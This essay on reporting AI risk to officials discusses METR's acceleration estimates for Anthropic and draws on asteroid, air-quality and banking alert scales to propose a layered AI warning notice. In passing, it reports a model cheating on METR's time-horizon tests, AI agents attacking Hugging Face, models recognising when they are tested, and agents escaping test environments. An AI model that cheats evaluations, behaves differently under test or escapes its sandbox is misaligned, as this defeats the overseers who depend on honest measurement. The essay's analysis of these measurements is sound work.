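If *s* is 0.55, that is about 2. A twelvefold gain at the desk can therefore mean that progress is only twice as fast. However, the 0.55 is invented, and the 12 comes partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service.

In September, an official could honestly have been given this sentence:

Two of Anthropic's claims can both be true: that Claude does about a quarter of the company's AI research work under human supervision, and that the company's progress has sped up but not doubled.

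It needed rewriting after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had let METR look at its internal data and interview about 15 employees over eleven weeks. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

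The public part of the evidence is an index, much like Epoch's, that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025 it has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not reflect some of the most important choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that without access to Anthropic's unreleased models, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

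The August figure was also less reassuring than it had sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

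On 9 November, Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner reads the two statements as compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An official who saw only the headlines could understandably think that Anthropic had changed its mind overnight.

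The updated version might be:

METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But METR is unsure of the figure, and most of its best evidence is secret. Anthropic says it has met its own warning threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

That is a lot to fit in a one-line note, and it took a lot of work. According to thezvi, METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The team was not unanimous, and METR writes that much of the evidence it can't publish had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic has all the data, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research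 group says*. In a filing on 2 November, the company admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

People turned the finding back into a single figure almost at once. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, opens under the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast". The presenter then gives the range, from 1.3 to 3, and explains that the finding is about tasks that are easy to measure, but readers who remember only the heading will miss both qualifications.

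### Vague sources and quarrelling sources

Several experiments suggest that people dislike contradiction more than vagueness. In *Conflict Aversion*, the psychologist Michael Smithson (1999) compared two situations that leave a reader equally uncertain. In the first, one source claims A and an equally believable source claims B. In the second, both sources say it could be A or B. Across three studies, people preferred the vague sources and considered the conflicting ones less trustworthy.

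Professionals who price risks respond similarly. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Laure Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries and varied what they were told about the probability of a loss. They charged more when the probability was uncertain than when it was precise, and most when the uncertainty came from disagreement among experts rather than from an imprecise forecast.

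The effect isn't universal. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous and colleagues repeated the comparison with insurers in the United States. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers tended to ask for higher premiums when experts gave conflicting estimates than when they agreed on a range. For house fires, they tended to do the opposite. AI disasters seem more like hurricanes than house fires, since nobody has a long record of past claims, but this is only an analogy.

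Admitting uncertainty about a single number does much less harm. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure on a subject such as migration or unemployment, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

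This is good news for a tester who wants to publish "11.3 hours, probably between 5 and 40". It is less relevant to one who has to publish 11.3, 71 and 270 together, because the experiments tested a range around one estimate, not several conflicting estimates. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that, across earlier studies, error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones.

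None of these participants had to answer to a minister. Unlike an actuary filling in a questionnaire, officials can ask questions, wait for a second opinion and send an analyst to find out more. They also have careers to protect. Disagreement among experts may lead a cautious actuary to raise the premium, but an official can use it as a reason to wait.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers results from evaluations of aid programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. If officials treat evidence about AI the same way, they may take month B as proof that the tests are flawed, since that is the easiest explanation for them to accept.

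*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports more encouraging results. National security professionals considered hypothetical decisions with the probabilities given either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering further information. The issuer of a divergence alarm would hope for the second effect. But each professional saw a stated probability, and month B doesn't come with one. Nobody seems to have tested how officials react to a warning that two AI indicators have diverged.

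### Who should do the interpreting

One could reply that ministers needn't read divergence alarms themselves. A few analysts could receive them, rule out the mundane explanations and send ministers a sentence when there was something to report. Britain already handles terrorism roughly this way, with analysts reading the intelligence and the public seeing only a threat level such as "severe". METR did the analysts' job for GPT-5.6 Sol in a post that takes five minutes to read.

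It is a good reply and takes few resources, provided that the analysts can get the evidence. In the Anthropic case, the relevant data were inside the company. A government team relying on published material in September could only have concluded that "both can be true". METR learned more because Anthropic gave it access, on condition that the company could redact whatever it wanted. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. thezvi backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest of the evidence.

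The analysts' sentence would also be a judgement, and the minister could check it no better than she can check a clock time. But the analysts would be answering a much narrower question than how close the world is to catastrophe. Later evidence can often settle why two measures disagree. If the analysts blame leaked exam questions and the models do just as well on new ones, everybody will know the analysts were wrong.

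Sometimes the disagreement between indicators is the most useful information a reader has. Averaging METR's three estimates for Sol would give a time horizon of more than 117 hours, a meaningless figure that matches none of the three. It would also leave out Sol's cheating, the result that anyone considering letting it work unsupervised would most want to know about.

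## Can a headline be kept without hiding disagreement?

Astronomers, air-quality offices and bank supervisors all publish simple figures about danger, and outsiders can check the basis for them. Each group had to leave something out, but they found different ways to reduce a complicated measurement to a short headline. An office that warns about AI could borrow from all three.

### An asteroid with a date

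The Torino Scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, rates the danger of a single asteroid or comet from 0 to 10. The level depends on the object's chance of hitting the Earth and the energy of the impact, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*.

NASA publishes a short text for each level. Level 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. According to the text, new observations will most likely return the object to level 0, and the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. At level 6, for a large object that could cause a global catastrophe, governments may need contingency plans if the encounter is less than thirty years away. In both cases the advice depends on how much time is left, which is not reflected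 in the number.

Astronomers adopted this wording after repeatedly finding objects with a small chance of hitting the Earth, then ruling out an impact with further observations. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day, which damaged the agency's credibility. In 2005 astronomers revised the scale's wording but left the numbers and calculations alone, according to Rayl (2005). They changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers".

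The new wording had its most public test twenty years later. A telescope in Chile reported asteroid 2024 YR4, about 55 metres wide, in December 2024. Astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032:

| Date in 2025 | NASA's chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Over 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 21 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | About 0.005% | 0 |

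The peak of 3.1 per cent was a record for an object of this size or larger, according to Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'*.

The chance rose before it fell because of geometry. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. When the line is shortened again to 100,000 kilometres, the chance rises to nearly 13 per cent if the Earth is still on it and falls to zero if it isn't.

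A 3.1 per cent chance of impact means that about 31 out of 32 such asteroids should miss. Even at its peak, the estimate was therefore by far most likely to fall to zero later, as the text for level 3 already explained.

### How people took the reversal

The agencies treated the fall in the estimated impact probability as the system working properly. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* described the rise and fall as a "well understood pattern". According to CBS News, the International Asteroid Warning Network had issued a memo about the asteroid on 29 January. After the fall, the network ended its work on the asteroid. Richard Binzel, who developed the Torino Scale, said that the true probability is either zero or one, and that any number in between is "just the space of your uncertainty". Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as relieved that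 the uncertainty didn't last for months, since it might have lasted until the asteroid's next visit in 2028.

Live Science wrote that people "needn't have worried", which is true only in hindsight, because nobody could have known on 18 February that the Earth would drop off the line. The coverage includes plenty of astronomers but no poll, so it doesn't show whether Yeomans was right in his old worry that people remember the withdrawn warning and trust the next one less.

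It probably helped that the agencies published the probability as well as the level. Their probabilities differed, with ESA's estimate peaking at 2.8 per cent, but the disagreement harmed nobody because both agencies were describing the same event on the same date.

The level alone leaves out a lot. It stayed at 3 while the chance of impact roughly tripled, and it would have stayed there at 50 per cent. It also covers only the Earth. When 2024 YR4 reached level 0, it still had a 1.7 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, according to The Watchers' *Impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 drops to 0.0017%* (February 2025). Chesley and his co-authors, writing about a more technical way to rank asteroids, considered such simplicity necessary for a public scale.

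More important for the comparison with AI, the Torino Scale has no level for all asteroids together. Congress had told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by February 2025 NASA had found only about 45 per cent, according to its scientist Paul Chodas in an interview with Michigan Public (2025). Even if every known asteroid were at level 0, an undiscovered one could still endanger the planet, so a headline index would have to include undiscovered asteroids as well. The Torino Scale's figure is so easy to check largely because its designers chose the easier problem of rating asteroids one at a time.

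### The worst reading wins

The Air Quality Index in the United States is a composite index with an unusual rule. Local agencies measure several pollutants and convert each reading to a common scale. AirNow-Tech's *AQI Calculations Overview* explains that the thresholds on this scale come from national air quality standards. The agencies then publish only the highest value:

$$\text{AQI} = \max(I_1, I_2, \dots, I_n)$$

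where each *I* is the converted reading for one pollutant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a metropolitan area with more than 350,000 people must report the index every day and name the pollutant responsible. The current text, in a copy on the regulations website CustomsMobile, has six categories, from "Good" (0 to 50) to "Hazardous" (301 and above). Above 100, the agency must also name the groups of people who are especially sensitive to that pollutant.

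Here are two invented days in the same city:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 160 | 145 |
| Ozone | 45 | 140 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 30 | 130 |
| Carbon monoxide | 20 | 120 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 15 | 115 |
| **Average** | **54** | **130** |
| **Published index** | **160, fine particles** | **145, fine particles** |

On Monday the air is smoky but otherwise clean. If the agency published an average across pollutants, it would rate the day "Moderate", and someone with asthma might go for a run. Under the actual rule, the agency rates the day "Unhealthy" and names smoke as the reason.

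The drawback is that Tuesday gets a lower index than Monday, although every pollutant is high and the mixture may well be harder on people's lungs. Residents also can't tell from the published figure that the other four pollutants have got much worse.

Among the four invented months of AI indicators, the rule would distinguish months B and C, which had the same average and spread. The highest reading in both is 2.5 standard deviations above trend, but the office would publish "2.5, test scores" for month B and "2.5, business adoption" for month C. Naming the indicator is enough to show that the months need different responses.

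But more smoke is always bad for people, whereas more businesses using AI may be good news, bad news or neither. An office would have to decide in advance which direction counts as worse for each indicator, and keep the list short to limit false alarms. With twenty independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of an alarming reading in a given month, the headline would be alarming in 64 per cent of months.

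### A number that supervisors may overrule

Bank supervisors start from a calculated figure for how much extra capital banks should hold, and can choose a different one if they explain why. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) set out how supervisors should make banks build up extra capital during a lending boom and let them use it when the boom ends.

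The Committee, where national supervisors agree on common standards, based its guide on what amounts to a divergence alarm. Private debt and the economy usually grow more or less together, apart from a slow upward trend in debt. To see whether debt has pulled ahead, supervisors divide total private credit by GDP, estimate the long-term trend of this ratio, and subtract the trend from the ratio. If the gap is *G* percentage points, the suggested buffer is

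$$B = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G \le 2 \\ 0.3125\,G - 0.625 & \text{if } 2 < G < 10 \\ 2.5 & \text{if } G \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The same formula appears in the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*.

In early 2006, private credit in the United Kingdom was 134.3 per cent of GDP and its trend was 128.1 per cent, a gap of 6.2 points. The formula gives a buffer of about 1.3 per cent, or £1.3 billion for a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the British banking crisis began, and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006. If the rule had existed then, supervisors would have had time to act on it.

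In 19 of the 24 banking crises in the Committee's historical data, the average gap in the year before the crisis was above 2, so the formula would have called for at least some extra capital. Those 19 include all nine crises that the Committee classed as very severe. This is an impressive record for one number, but the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly because they fitted these same crises, and fitting past crises is easier than predicting the next one.

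The gap missed the 2007 crisis in Germany, averaging minus 11 beforehand, because the trouble came from German banks' exposures abroad. The Committee reduced this problem by basing each bank's requirement on the buffers in all the countries where it lends. Germany also had a false alarm, or nearly one, in the late 1990s, when the formula would have required extra capital. The banks came under severe strain a little later, but there was no full crisis.

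The guide is least useful for deciding when to let banks use the capital. In the first quarter of 2009 the British gap reached 23.8 points, because GDP was falling while credit had kept rising. A supervisor who followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum in the middle of the crisis it was meant for. The Committee warned about this and told supervisors not to rely on the guide mechanically.

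Supervisors must still publish the guide regularly and explain any decision to set a different buffer. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the guide, concedes that many criticisms have merit but calls it a "robust single indicator" of growing financial weakness. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, used EU country data to argue that the guide doesn't always work best for covering banks' loan losses. Supervisors who agree with either side can use the same rule because it lets them depart from the number.

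This freedom means that a supervisor who is afraid of annoying banks can always find a reason to wait. But if the formula gives 2.5 per cent and the supervisor chooses zero, everybody can see the gap and read the supervisor's reason for it. Makers of AI clocks could quite easily publish both figures too. If IMD published a calculated time of 15 minutes to midnight next to its panel's 18, readers would know that the experts were less worried than the formula implied, and the experts would have to explain why.

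Few people outside finance have heard of the buffer, but that hardly matters because the banks that must act on it are legally required to know about it.

### A report without a score

The best-known official assessment of AI risk, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no headline figure. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into eight kinds, from cyberattacks to effects on the job market, and describes the evidence for each.

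An official who protects hospital computers can go straight to the section on cyberattacks. She learns that in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, that criminals already use AI, and that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Her colleague in the employment ministry learns that economists disagree about future job losses and that early evidence shows no effect on total employment. An overall score would have mixed these findings and helped neither official.

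Leaving out a score also made it easier to change the scope between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. If both editions had carried a score, readers would have compared the two numbers even though they measured different things.

But ministers get no headline they can repeat. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opens with the finding that AI's trajectory is "deeply uncertain", which is correct but gives an official very little to act on. Bengio and colleagues don't rank the eight risks, so she can't tell from their report whether to spend her next million on laboratory security or on retraining clerks. They also deliberately make no policy recommendations. That was probably a condition for getting so many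 governments to take part, but it leaves the fourth question of policy legibility unanswered.

The International AI Safety Report describes an *evidence dilemma*, in which governments that act early may entrench useless measures, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A good summary of the evidence clarifies this dilemma but does not resolve it.

Some of its findings also go out of date sooner than others, and readers can't tell which ones have. The evidence goes up to December 2025. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it all "came together in a real system". He was speaking as co-chair of a United Nations panel, according to Hindustan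 Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The same month, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* presented the February findings to Kenyan readers as news.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too quickly for one report a year, and they began to publish shorter updates in between. These updates help, but an official still needs to know by what date she should stop relying on the latest one.

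### A notice for month B

An office could combine these methods in a short notice with several layers. The top layer would be a threat level with four steps, which describe how much the reader has to do:

1. Routine: nobody needs to do anything.
2. Check: analysts investigate.
3. Prepare: departments get measures ready.
4. Act: departments carry them out.

As with the capital buffer, a rule would suggest the level. It might suggest level 2 if the spread between the four indicators is above 1.5 or any one of them is more than 2 standard deviations above trend, and level 3 if their average is above 2. Month A would get level 1, months B and C level 2, and month D, in which all four indicators are far above trend, level 3. The staff could choose another level if they published their reasons. Only they could set level 4, since no formula should trigger emergency measures by itself.

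The notice for month B might look like this:

> **Level 2 (check): AI test scores are far above trend, but reported incidents and business use are below it.** This notice was issued on 5 March and expires on 30 April unless the office renews it. Test scores are 7.5 points above their three-year trend, and models are also completing longer tasks than expected. If the trends are right, a month this odd should happen by chance no more than about once in nine years. The likely causes are leaked questions or cheating (45%), real progress that businesses haven't caught up with (35%), unreported use and accidents (10%), and something else (10%). One of the five analysts thinks unreported accidents are the most likely cause. The office has high confidence that the indicators disagree and low confidence about the reason. As the next check, the best model will answer 400 unpublished questions, with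 results due on 19 March. The office advises ministers not to sign contracts or change rules because of the new scores before then, and advises regulators to ask developers now for their records of accidents.

The check has to be able to distinguish real progress from leaked questions, and the office can work out beforehand whether it will. Suppose the model scored 80 per cent on the old questions when the trend predicted 72.5. It should get about 320 of the 400 new questions right if its progress is real, but about 290 if leaked questions explain the whole jump. The office could announce that it will treat 305 or more as a sign of real progress. By chance, a model that had really improved would fall short about one time in 40, and a model that hadn't would pass about one time in 20. With only 100 questions, both mistakes would be far more common.

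This assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. To find out, the testers could give both sets to an older model that hadn't been exposed to either. The check can't show whether companies are hiding accidents, so the notice also includes a request for their records.

### The notice and the four questions

The notice states clearly what the issuer measured. Its first line names three of the four indicators, and the fourth comes soon after. The baseline is a three-year trend. An official can understand that much, but she has to trust that the office fitted the trend sensibly, and three years is a short record.

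The office's answer about certainty is better than the one in the British announcement of April 2026 because it separates confidence in the data from confidence in the explanation. The percentages are still judgements, but the public can check them once the cause is known. One way to score them is to add up the squared errors over the four explanations. If the questions turn out to have leaked, the office's penalty is about 0.45, compared with 0.75 if it had given each explanation 25 per cent. If the cause turns out to be unreported accidents, the penalty is about 1.15, and the dissenting analyst will deserve more attention next time.

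On the last question, the notice gives ministers and regulators different instructions, both easy to carry out. Most ministers need to read only its first and last lines. Because the notice has an expiry date, somebody must review it by the end of April, so it can't stay in force for years like the American alert for air passengers.

A newspaper could still print "AI alert raised to level 2" and leave out everything else, and no format can prevent that. The office can make it less likely by always including any disagreement between the indicators in the headline with the level, just as an American city has to name the pollutant when it reports its air quality. An editor would then have to remove the disagreement on purpose.

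Issuing one of these notices also takes more work than setting a clock. A clock's makers are finished once they agree on a time, but each notice commits its issuer to a test, a deadline and a public result. An office that issued one every month would need a much larger staff or would start to miss its deadlines. Several missed deadlines would harm its reputation more than a level set one step too high.

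### What asteroids and air have

Even a well-written notice about AI will be less reliable than an asteroid warning, because people who study AI haven't agreed on the event they are predicting, while astronomers agree that theirs is a collision between two bodies on a particular day. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet that definition, since people stopped it. The UN panel sets a lower threshold, a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the panel was not reassured that the attack had ended. Two offices could therefore issue opposite notices about the same incident without either making a mistake.

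Astronomers also have the law of gravity. Each new observation of the asteroid 2024 YR4 narrowed the range of possible paths, and two agencies separately calculated impact probabilities of 2.8 and 3.1 per cent. No equation turns AI test scores into a probability of disaster, and more testing doesn't always bring the answers closer together. Estimates for a single model were 11, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Unlike asteroids, AI models can also react to being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

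Officials who report on air quality have the advantage of a long record of how bad air affects people. They can compare daily readings with hospital admissions. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with earlier warnings.

Banking is a closer comparison to AI risk than astronomy or air quality. Lending doesn't follow physical laws, and banks change their behaviour when supervisors change the rules. The definition of a banking crisis is also slightly vague, and the Basel Committee admits to "a small degree of judgement" in how it classified past ones. The Committee still built a useful guide because it had 24 crises to learn from.

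An AI office could begin with smaller events that people can agree on, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment or a thief stealing a model from a developer. It could then record which notices came before them and which explanations proved right. At two notices a year, the office would need twelve years to collect as many cases as the Committee had.
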